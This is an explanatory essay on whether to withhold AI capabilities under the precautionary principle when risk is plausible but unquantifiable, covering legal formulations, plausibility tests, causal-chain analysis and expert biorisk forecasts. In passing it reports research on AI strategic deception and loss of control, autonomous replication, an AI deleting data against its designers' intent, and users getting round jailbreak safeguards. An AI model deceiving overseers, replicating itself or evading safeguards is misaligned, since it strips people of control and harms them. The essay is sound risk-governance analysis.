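# Withholding an AI capability as a precaution when the risk is plausible but cannot be quantified

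## What the precautionary principle says, and what it means to withhold a capability

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious or irreversible threat. The principle grew out of environmental law, where regulators had to decide about emissions, pesticides and new crops before anyone could prove what harm these would do. AI developers face the same kind of decision. Suppose a company has finished testing a new model. The tests do not show that the model would help someone cause a mass-casualty event, but they cannot rule it out, and nobody on the testing team can defend an estimate of how likely it is. The company must choose whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. A regulator with authority over the release has the same options.

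The precautionary principle bears less directly on whether to withhold a capability than its reputation suggests, because most versions give a reason to act without specifying what action to take.

### The terms of the decision

A capability is something an AI system can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not its developer lets users access it. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens may still have the capability to answer them. The refusal is a safeguard, a specific measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Output filters and account monitoring are also safeguards. Mitigation means making a capability available with safeguards in place, and residual risk is the risk that remains.

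Withholding a capability means not creating it, or not making it available to some or all users. Besides shelving a model, a developer can withhold a capability by keeping certain material out of the training data so that the model never acquires a skill, or by giving a finished model only to a few vetted laboratories. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and modify it, so a developer that publishes them also gives up control over the safeguards.

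Two feared harms recur in arguments about withholding. Biological uplift is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to make or use a biological weapon, compared with a stated baseline such as what they could do with a search engine. Autonomous replication is an AI system obtaining computing resources and running working copies of itself without human help. It may not require the malicious or reckless user that biological uplift does.

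### Four formulations

UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005), by an expert group of the organisation's ethics commission, COMEST, traces the principle to a German clean-air bill of 1970, though some specialists say it originated in Sweden. The OECD cites academic work that identified at least 19 definitions, and none is universally accepted. Four of these definitions show how much they vary.

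The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it forbids using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to it, so long as they do not offer scientific uncertainty as their justification. Under this principle, the company with the inconclusive tests could not justify releasing the model as it is on the grounds that nobody has proved it dangerous, but it could still argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

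The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* is more demanding than Rio. About thirty scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew it up at a 1998 conference held by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy body. They dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, so any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough. They wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken", where Rio only removes an obstacle to taking them. They also put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. This changes the AI case, because a developer that admits its tests cannot rule out the harm has not met that burden. Turner and Hartzell caution that the statement's core sentence does not logically imply this shift in the burden. The drafters added it separately, and one can accept either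 without the other.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the nearest thing to a manual. Officials may turn to the principle once they have identified potentially negative effects and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whatever measures they then take must meet six requirements. The measures should be

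- proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations get comparable treatment;
- consistent with measures already taken in similar circumstances;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- subject to review in the light of new scientific data;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

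These apply fairly easily to AI releases. Two models with the same test results should get the same treatment, whoever built them, and a developer that withholds a model should say who will run the experiments that might justify releasing it. Proportionality is harder to apply because it presupposes that somebody has already chosen a level of protection, a choice the Commission regards as "eminently political". Where no regulator has made that choice, the company decides how much risk everyone else will bear.

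In 2005, UNESCO's group offered a working definition that took earlier criticisms into account. It requires people to act to "avoid or diminish" any "morally unacceptable harm" that their activities might cause, provided the harm is scientifically plausible, even if it is uncertain. Harm is morally unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without regard for the human rights of the people affected. The actions must come before the harm occurs and be proportionate to how serious it could be.

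The philosopher Neil A. Manson found that all such formulations share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell take as their starting point. Each has a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much one must know about the causal connection between the activity and the harm; and a remedy. Specifying these parts differently produces different principles, and only some of them are sensible.

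| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponement of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| SEHN (Wingspread) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
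| European Commission | Effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, but no sufficiently certain assessment | Anything from no action to a total ban, within the six requirements |
| UNESCO | Morally unacceptable harm | Scientifically plausible but uncertain | Action to avoid or diminish the harm |

### Permission, obligation and the burden of proof

Writers usually sort these versions into weak and strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats Rio as the weaker claim and Wingspread as the stronger. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a briefing for the European Parliament, distinguishes three interpretations. Under the minimal interpretation, uncertainty does not justify inaction; under the median, it justifies action; and under the maximal, it makes regulation necessary until someone has proved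 the absence of hazard. According to *Precautions & nature*, no reasonable person could object to the weak versions, while the strong ones would require fundamentally rethinking regulatory policy.

Much of the hostility to the principle is aimed at the maximal version, which official bodies have not adopted. Bourguignon reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) describes the principle as a strategy for dealing carefully with uncertainty, and holds that doubts about a technology do not necessarily mean keeping it off the market. The European Commission counts a decision to do nothing as a possible response, alongside funding research or warning the public. People tend to quote selectively from its position on total bans, which is that a ban may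 be disproportionate in some cases and may be the only possible response in others.

UNESCO's group read the Commission differently. In its comparison of definitions, Rio requires governments only to consider precautionary intervention, whereas the Commission's version requires them to intervene to maintain the European Union's chosen high level of protection. The Communication does not support this reading, since it allows authorities to decide not to act, but European law as a whole gives it some basis. Bourguignon quotes a 2002 judgment in which a European Union court described the principle as requiring authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment. That obligation comes from the principle together with the authorities' existing duty to protect the public. Similarly, the principle could oblige an AI company to act if the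 company has promised, or is required by statute, to keep catastrophic risk below some level. For a company under no such duty, the official versions do little more than permit action.

The strong versions have the most force on the burden of proof, which determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. European law already reverses this burden for drugs, pesticides and food additives. Producers need approval before they sell, and the law treats their products as hazardous until they have done the scientific work to show otherwise. The European Commission accepts this as one way of applying the principle but refuses to make it a general rule, and wants officials to decide case by case. An AI developer could reasonably argue that chatbots differ from these products, but a critic could answer that a model that may help someone build a weapon should also be checked before release.

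### Acting on evidence that is not yet science

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a model that explains why it can be reasonable to act on evidence that scientists would not accept as proof. Scientists admit a claim to the body of accepted knowledge, which he calls the scientific corpus, only on strong evidence, because later research will build on it and a false claim can mislead a whole field. Policy mostly draws on the corpus, and for most purposes that works well. But the corpus does not include dangers that the data make plausible but do not establish. For these, Hansson describes a direct route from the data to the policy decision that bypasses the corpus. On his account, the precautionary principle justifies using that route.

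He illustrates it with an invented case. Researchers feed pigs a product containing nanoparticles, and some of the pigs develop liver cancer. Certain baby creams contain the same nanoparticles. Toxicologists find no sign that the particles pass through healthy skin, but they have no data on infected skin. The claim "These particles cause cancer in babies" does not belong in the corpus, but an agency could still have good reason to take the cream off the shelves while someone investigates whether it is true.

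When policy makers use the bypass, they should consider the same types of evidence as scientists do and judge its strength in the same way. Only the required level of evidence may differ, and setting that level is a matter of policy. These rules are useful for AI. Suppose that in a small trial, a dozen novices with access to a model do slightly better at laboratory tasks than a dozen without. The result is too weak to establish biological uplift. Developers should not overstate it because they are worried about the stakes, or dismiss it because they are keen to launch. They may say openly that the evidence is weak and then argue about whether weak evidence is enough. Biologists did roughly this in 1974, when they suspended some recombinant DNA experiments because they suspected a hazard.

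Hansson's model also separates precaution from mere anxiety, because the bypass must start from scientific data.

### Avoiding a risk or reducing it

None of this tells the company whether to withhold its model or release it with safeguards, because the principle's drafters have left the remedy looser than any other part. Turner and Hartzell point out that "precautionary measure" can mean four things. One can abstain from a risky activity, take preventive measures that make harm from it less likely, take mitigative measures that reduce the amount of harm while it goes on, or prepare ameliorative measures that repair the damage afterwards. In the AI case, withholding is full or partial abstinence. Trained refusals are preventive, an arrangement with cloud companies to shut down runaway copies of a model would be mitigative, and a compensation fund would be ameliorative. (AI developers use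 "mitigation" more broadly, to include preventive measures.) UNESCO's phrase "avoid or diminish" covers all four. So does the philosopher David Resnik's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. It calls for reasonable measures to "prevent or mitigate" threats that are plausible and serious.

But the measures are not interchangeable when the probability is unknown. A filter that stops nine in ten dangerous requests leaves a tenth of an unknown quantity, so the remaining risk is also unknown. Withholding the capability removes the model's own contribution to the risk without anyone having to measure it, although another developer may soon supply the same capability. Turner and Hartzell point out that choosing the most effective precaution requires understanding how the activity leads to harm, but the principle is invoked because that understanding is lacking. This is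 presumably a bigger problem for safeguards than for withholding, because a safeguard has to fit the particular way the harm would happen.

Turner and Hartzell write that "even abstinence has a cost," and the loss from withholding a capable model could be large. The same system might help one person make a pathogen and another make the vaccine. If releasing and withholding could both plausibly cause grave harm, people can invoke the principle against either, and it no longer helps them choose. UNESCO's group notes that ordinary morality favours holding back, because people generally bear more responsibility for what they do than for what they leave undone. Decision theorists, by contrast, treat acts and omissions alike. Arguably the moral difference matters less for a regulator, whose job includes preventing the harms of inaction.

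The European Commission comes closest to a rule for choosing between withholding a capability and releasing it with safeguards. It says officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that achieve an equivalent level of protection, such as reduced exposure or tighter controls. Safeguards are therefore preferable if they protect as well as withholding would. The Commission does not explain how to show equivalence when the risk cannot be measured, which is largely what developers and their critics disagree about.

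### Three conditions for considering withholding

Withholding is the most restrictive remedy available, so justifying it takes more than citing the Rio Declaration or the Wingspread Statement. Whether it deserves serious consideration depends on three conditions, drawn from the damage and knowledge conditions in Manson's structure.

The harm must be plausible, which means that it has specific scientific support and is more than a mere possibility, which one could claim of almost anything. Manson shows that if the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to demand a precaution, the same argument would rule out the precaution, since it too might end in catastrophe. But Turner and Hartzell warn that requiring very strict knowledge of the harm would keep the principle from applying to the uncertain cases for which people devised it.

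The risk must also be unquantifiable, meaning that the evidence supports neither a single probability nor a range narrow enough to settle the decision. UNESCO's group uses this condition to distinguish precaution from prevention. Developers or regulators who have reliable probabilities can agree on an acceptable level of risk and take measures to stay below it, as engineers do, so they don't need the precautionary principle. Those without reliable probabilities need another decision rule, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

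Finally, the harm must be catastrophic and irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it later without unacceptable sacrifice. This is stricter than Rio, which requires only "serious or irreversible" harm. The stricter standard suits withholding because, when a harm is limited and repairable, a developer can release the model with safeguards, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. It will usually learn more that way than by withholding the model.

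## Testing whether the feared harm is plausible

Withholding a capability is worth considering only if the feared harm is plausible. The mere possibility of harm is not enough, because withholding the capability could also cause harm.

### Manson's objection

Manson objects to what he calls the catastrophe principle, which says that if an activity might have a catastrophic effect, for all anyone knows, people should take the precaution against it. This principle combines the gravest damage condition with the weakest possible knowledge condition. Turner and Hartzell explain his objection through Pascal's wager, the argument that one should become a Christian because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The well-known reply is that there might just as well be a god who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear, so Pascal's reasoning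 counts against belief as much as for it.

The same problem arises with a model that might help a terrorist start a pandemic or help scientists stop one. Adding a proviso that the precaution must not itself risk catastrophe does not help, because by this standard every precaution does. The amended principle would never justify any of them. The terrorist may be the more likely danger, but showing this takes evidence about how each harm would come about, which the catastrophe principle does not require.

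### A minimum standard of plausibility

Defenders of precaution generally accept the objection and strengthen the knowledge condition. Stephen Gardiner, who interprets the precautionary principle as a limited form of maximin, restricts it to "realistic" outcomes. Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement". *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014) discusses a de minimis requirement to ignore sufficiently improbable risks. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) treats all three as the same idea and calls the outcomes that pass "real possibilities".

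A plausibility test is not quite the same as a de minimis limit, which is a limit on probability. Carter and Peterson allow that this could be the subjective probability of the relevant experts, but someone still has to estimate it. Resnik instead asks for scientific arguments, such as coherence with existing knowledge, analogy or precedent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible that it will happen. Resnik's approach suits the AI case better, since a testing team that cannot defend a probability can still give its reasons for worry.

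Probability limits have another difficulty, which Carter and Peterson illustrate with a substance that may cause cancer. Suppose an assessor puts the chance at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is right. Multiplying the two gives one in a hundred billion, so the less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer the substance looks. Hopster replies that multiplying is correct if one holds the outcome fixed at the realistic worst case, because shaky evidence for an outcome makes it less credible. This works when the shaky evidence is evidence of danger. In Carter and Peterson's example it is evidence of safety, and the other 99% has to go somewhere. If it goes to a probability of one in a thousand, the overall chance is

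0.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.99 × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.001,

or about a million times the original estimate. So a developer cannot dismiss a harm by citing a low estimate from a test that nobody trusts. Distrust of the test is not evidence of danger either, and the support for the harm still has to come from somewhere.

Hopster accepts less evidence when more is at stake, but only once the harm has met the minimum standard. Otherwise a sufficiently horrifying story would need no evidence, and Manson's objection would apply again. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks will cause widespread illness, which fails the standard however bad the illness would be, because it has no credible scientific basis. Some critics object that too much then depends on where the minimum lies. Hopster concedes that the boundary is vague but points out that there are clear cases on either side.

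### Support that is specific to the danger

Hansson offers a more usable minimum. The support for a danger must be specific to that danger, and it must be stronger than the support for rival suppositions that would recommend the opposite action. He applies this to the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Science cannot prove that the vaccine will never contribute to autism in any child. But it cannot prove this of merry-go-rounds or ice cream either, so the doubt is not specific to the vaccine. It is also no less plausible that the vaccine protects against autism, so the doubt gives parents no reason to refuse it. (Competent epidemiological studies have found no connection, and the paper that started the scare was fraudulent.)

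Hansson takes an example from John Weckert and James Moor, who compared a plausible fear about nanotechnology, that nanoparticles harm people, with an implausible one, "gray goo". Scientists know that small asbestos particles cause disease, so it is reasonable to suspect that nanoparticles might too. People regularly breathe in nanoparticles without apparent harm, and the evidence is too weak to call harm probable, but the suspicion deserves testing and could justify some precaution in the meantime.

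In the gray goo scenario, tiny self-replicating robots multiply out of control and consume everything around them. This would be far worse than a lung disease, but it requires a kind of self-replication that may not be possible. Weckert and Moor allow that the hypothesis may be true but still call it "practically pointless". That assessment would change if a laboratory built such a robot.

### Testing the chain link by link

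The gray goo scenario fails at a single step, and a developer can look for similar steps by writing down everything that has to happen between the capability and the harm. These steps matter because, as Carter and Peterson explain, evidence justifies acting against an activity only if it bears on the connection between that activity and the damage. A model's high score on a test of virology knowledge doesn't show that the model would lead to a pandemic, and neither does an estimate of the pandemic's casualties.

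In an invented case, a company's new model is good at finding flaws in software, and the company fears that attackers will use it to cause a national blackout that lasts for weeks and kills thousands. The company marks each link in the chain from the model to the deaths as observed, supported by analogy or assumed.

| Link | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws in power-station software | Observed | Testers watched it do this on copies of the software |
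| An attacker gets this help despite the safeguards | Supported by analogy | Users got round similar safeguards on the company's last model |
| The attacker takes control of many stations at once | Assumed | Nobody has checked how many stations share the flaws |
| Engineers cannot restore power for weeks | Assumed | Nobody has asked the grid operators |

A link is observed if someone has seen it happen with this system, or a very similar one, in conditions close to real use. It is supported by analogy if something comparable has happened and there is reason to think the resemblance matters, as with asbestos. Any other link is assumed, however reasonable it sounds. Hopster's questions for judging whether a possibility is real help classify each link. He asks whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, and whether there are historical precedents.

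The company should then look for missing links. This chain leaves out the need for an attacker who wants to cause a long blackout, has the patience to prepare one, and can reach the stations' control systems from outside. Missing links like these often concern people and physical equipment, which software testers may not think to include.

The long blackout scenario does not currently pass the plausibility test. The company has good grounds to think that its model could help someone break into a power station, and that may be reason enough for safeguards, but the step from a break-in to thousands of deaths is guesswork. Grid operators could probably settle that last step in an afternoon. General knowledge can also support a step that nobody has measured. In Hansson's baby cream example, nobody had data on infected skin, but damaged skin is generally a weaker barrier than healthy skin, so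 the suspicion had some basis.

A sequence of modestly supported steps is less plausible than any single step, because every step must happen for the harm to occur. A harm that could occur in several independent ways is more plausible than the most likely of them alone, so the company should write out the alternatives too.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered that property's full scope and would generalise to real use. They classed a study as speculative if it failed on any of these criteria. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible",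 with several independent demonstrations, though mostly in artificial settings. They rated situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", because the best study found evidence against it and the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorisation.

Uuk and colleagues rated no property higher than weakly plausible, and they gave loss of control as a whole the same rating. These ratings describe the strength of the evidence and are not probabilities. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't rule out greater capabilities in newer systems. The researchers also did not model how the properties combine, which usually determines whether a chain succeeds or fails.

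They conclude that weak plausibility calls for a structured search for evidence. Hopster similarly suggests that further research may be the right response to preliminary findings. Evidence for only part of the causal chain leading to harm may therefore justify experiments, perhaps with a short release delay while they run, before it justifies withholding the model indefinitely.

The harms of withholding need to be tested in the same way. If the company argues that keeping the model back would leave grid operators unable to find flaws in their systems before attackers do, it has to show that operators would use the model, that they would repair what it found in time, and that attackers could find the same flaws without it. If these steps are better supported than the steps leading to a blackout, the company has a reason to give the model at least to the operators. The argument that a less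 careful rival will release a similar model instead holds only if there is a rival with a comparable model, it is less careful, and its release depends on what this company does.

### Vivid stories and impossible standards

A detailed story can seem better supported than a vague one, even though each added detail is another thing that must be true. In the blackout case, the impressive demonstration on real software can make a reviewer too confident about the links nobody has examined. A reviewer can guard against this by reading the assumed links first and asking what would be left of the story without them.

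The opposite error is to demand proof of the whole causal chain before acting. Regulators did this with asbestos, and by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Some people have demanded proof in bad faith. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris started and funded an ostensibly independent organisation which argued that nobody should act against a suspected danger without full scientific proof. Its main purpose was to create doubt about the harm from passive smoking.

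With AI, the proof may be impossible to get. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically and responsibly. For example, nobody should let a system escape to find out whether it can. They also warn that loss of control may look less well evidenced than comparably dangerous risks with simpler causes, and they want regulators to adjust their expectations accordingly. This is reasonable for steps that nobody can safely test, but it would be a mistake to extend it to every complicated scenario, because a scenario that depends on more steps has more ways of not happening.

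The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice as one between false positives (seeing a danger that isn't there) and false negatives (missing one that is). Scientists ordinarily try hardest to avoid false positives. Several philosophers argue that regulators should worry more about false negatives, because wrongly believing that a product is safe can be disastrous. This argument supports accepting evidence from analogy as well as observation, but a proposed link between a capability and a harm still needs some evidence.

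### Whether expert opinion is enough

Much of the public case for precaution about AI rests on what experts believe. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to regulate against human extinction by AI, and they rely heavily on warnings from prominent researchers. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on the threat, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable. In their view, general agreement that the risk is "non-zero" is enough to establish the duty, given how great the harm would be.

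Manson's objection applies to this argument because a non-zero risk is only a possible one, and there is also a non-zero risk that regulating AI leads to catastrophe. The survey is better evidence than the phrase "non-zero risk" suggests, because the researchers surveyed presumably had reasons for their answers. Hopster counts the level and quality of expert consensus among the signs of a real possibility. The philosopher Dominic Roser goes further and treats even scientists' tone of voice as evidence about climate change, though Hopster doubts that all such weak sources would meet the minimum standard.

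Uuk and colleagues complain that most analyses of loss of control offer high-level arguments or speculative scenarios and include little systematic assessment of whether the underlying capabilities exist. But they do not think their own review refutes the theoretical arguments, since the dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems more capable than any tested so far.

How much an expert's opinion should count depends on which link in the chain it concerns. If a grid engineer says that stations of a certain type cannot restart without outside power, that is enough to mark the link as supported, because engineers have seen this happen and can explain the mechanism. An AI researcher asked about the chance of catastrophe this century has to judge politics, biology and military behaviour as well as AI, and has no record of similar forecasts to learn from. The researcher's answer is a good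 reason to ask for the chain of events behind it, but it cannot replace that chain.

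## Testing whether the risk can be quantified

A company that has found a plausible harm should next try to quantify the risk. If the estimate is accurate enough, the company can weigh expected harm against expected benefit. The accuracy required depends on the decision, and sometimes an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred is enough.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as they do in roulette. Under uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The evidence often falls between the two, so a decision about withholding a capability needs more than these two categories.

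The most quantifiable risks have probabilities backed by data. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can work to such a limit because they test components repeatedly and investigate crashes.

Often the evidence supports only a range, but every value in the range leads to the same decision. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Suppose an assessor can say only that the risk from a new plant is between one in a billion and one in ten million. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, but the whole range is broadly acceptable, so nobody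 needs to narrow it.

If the assessor's range instead ran from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the regulator could not tell whether the plant was very safe or intolerably dangerous. A risk is unquantifiable only when the range is this wide and no evidence favours one part of it over another. Only then is there a case for a precautionary rule instead of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### An illustrative calculation

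The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real model. A company fears that its new model would help people carry out a mass-casualty attack. Its analysts think that there would be between 0.1 and 10 attempts a year using the model, and that each would have between a 0.0001 and a 0.01 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks a year is therefore between

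0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1,

or between one every 100,000 years and one every ten years. Each input is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

Suppose also that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people and that the model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Expected deaths then range from 1 to 10,000 a year. Cost-benefit analysis favours release at the bottom of the range and withholding at the top. The two sides balance at 0.005 attacks a year, where expected deaths equal lives saved.

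The company might try to solve this problem by averaging over the range, but it could do so in several ways. It could treat every value of each input as equally likely. It could instead treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that an attempt rate between 0.1 and 1 is as probable as one between 1 and 10. It could also assume that the two inputs rise together, since a model that makes attacks easier may attract more attackers.

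| Assumption | Expected attacks a year | Expected deaths a year | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle order of magnitude for both inputs | 0.001 | 100 | Release |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, inputs independent | 0.0046 | about 460 | Release |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, inputs rising together | 0.011 | about 1,090 | Withhold |
| Every value equally likely, inputs independent | 0.026 | about 2,550 | Withhold |

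The analysts have no evidence for preferring one row to another, so whoever chooses the averaging method in effect decides whether to release the model.

The same range would be precise enough for an easier decision. A filter that halved each attempt's chance of success would save between half a life and 5,000 lives a year. If the filter cost almost nothing and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, the company should install it even if the true figure were at the bottom of that range. So a risk that can't be quantified well enough to decide whether to withhold a model can still be quantified well enough to justify a safeguard.

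### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They go through the ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Car insurers use records of similar drivers to estimate risk, but there are no records of anything similar to extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but neither is a guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. This leaves the forecaster's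 own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements vary a great deal. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

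Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers deciding which forecaster to trust can learn almost nothing from track records about skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and on those the better forecaster gains very little. Writing ε for the 1% floor, the overall advantage is roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule. Random noise in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the advantage takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

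Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy and accept that forecasts may be useful to companies making their own decisions. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess does not justify it. In their view, governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

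The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he points out that policymakers have acted on risks they could not calculate in areas such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though he grants that AI is currently more uncertain than any of these. He also denies that AI experts invent their estimates. He thinks they can divide an extinction scenario into parts, each of which has precedents, then estimate a probability for each part and multiply the probabilities together. AI systems already outperform people at chess and on many standardised tests. Some have pursued goals their designers did not intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Humans and invasive animals have both driven other species to extinction.

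Multiplying the component probabilities helps less than Tokson suggests. A precedent shows that something can happen, but not how often. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, but it is hard to derive a percentage for AI from that, and multiplying several vague numbers gives a vaguer one. His use of these estimates is also hard to reconcile with his argument for maximin, which he recommends because the probabilities are so uncertain. If the estimates were reliable, policymakers could do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

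Narayanan and Kapoor's case against estimates of extinction risk is more convincing than their policy advice. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether the same uncertainty applies to their own position. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about probabilities that nobody can check. And if a good policy must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, it should presumably also be worthwhile when the risk is high. Their evidence is a good reason to class extinction by AI as an unquantifiable risk, but governments still have to decide what to do about it.

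### Expert estimates of a human-caused epidemic

A narrower harm over a shorter period may be easier to estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They asked the respondents how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that probability would change if AI systems acquired certain capabilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

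The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

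Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The condition for the higher estimate was therefore met before the institute published the survey. The inaccurate forecast also suggests that the experts knew less about AI than about biology, which is a reason to be careful with their other answers.

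The 95% confidence interval around each median in the institute's chart shows how precisely the survey estimated the median expert's answer, not how widely experts' answers varied. A later survey gives more information about disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. The 25th percentile was 0.005% and the 75th was 1%, which is 200 times as high, and up to half of the forecasters gave answers outside that range.

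Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results of a laboratory trial in which AI had helped novices less than most of the forecasters had expected. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Some of this convergence is probably an improvement, because the forecasters had learned from the trial. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can lead people to agree without knowing more.

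The 2025 survey may not represent experts in general. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out its response rate of about 3%. The institute invited about 1,500 experts, told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and got 46 completed surveys. Experts who already worry about engineered pandemics are presumably more willing to spend that much time.

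These figures also do not isolate the contribution of the model a company is deciding whether to release. The median expert expected the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI in general reached a certain level. If other developers already offer models at that level, withholding one more would avert only part of the increase, perhaps very little of it. The surveys are useful evidence for screening DNA orders, which is fairly cheap, but much weaker evidence for withholding a particular model with large benefits.

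### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Companies have to make release decisions before forecasters agree, and Koessler and colleagues consider what companies should compare their test results with. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might refuse to raise the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. It describes what the model can do rather than how likely harm is.

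Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in theory, because harm is what people ultimately care about. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after seeing its results, that the risk is acceptable. And a company that commits to a level of risk rather than to particular safeguards can replace a safeguard when a better one becomes available.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm. Risk thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The paper proposes that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how capabilities could lead to harm and work out roughly which capability would take the risk over that limit. The company would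 then base its release decisions mainly on whether the model had that capability, using risk estimates to inform those decisions but not to determine them.

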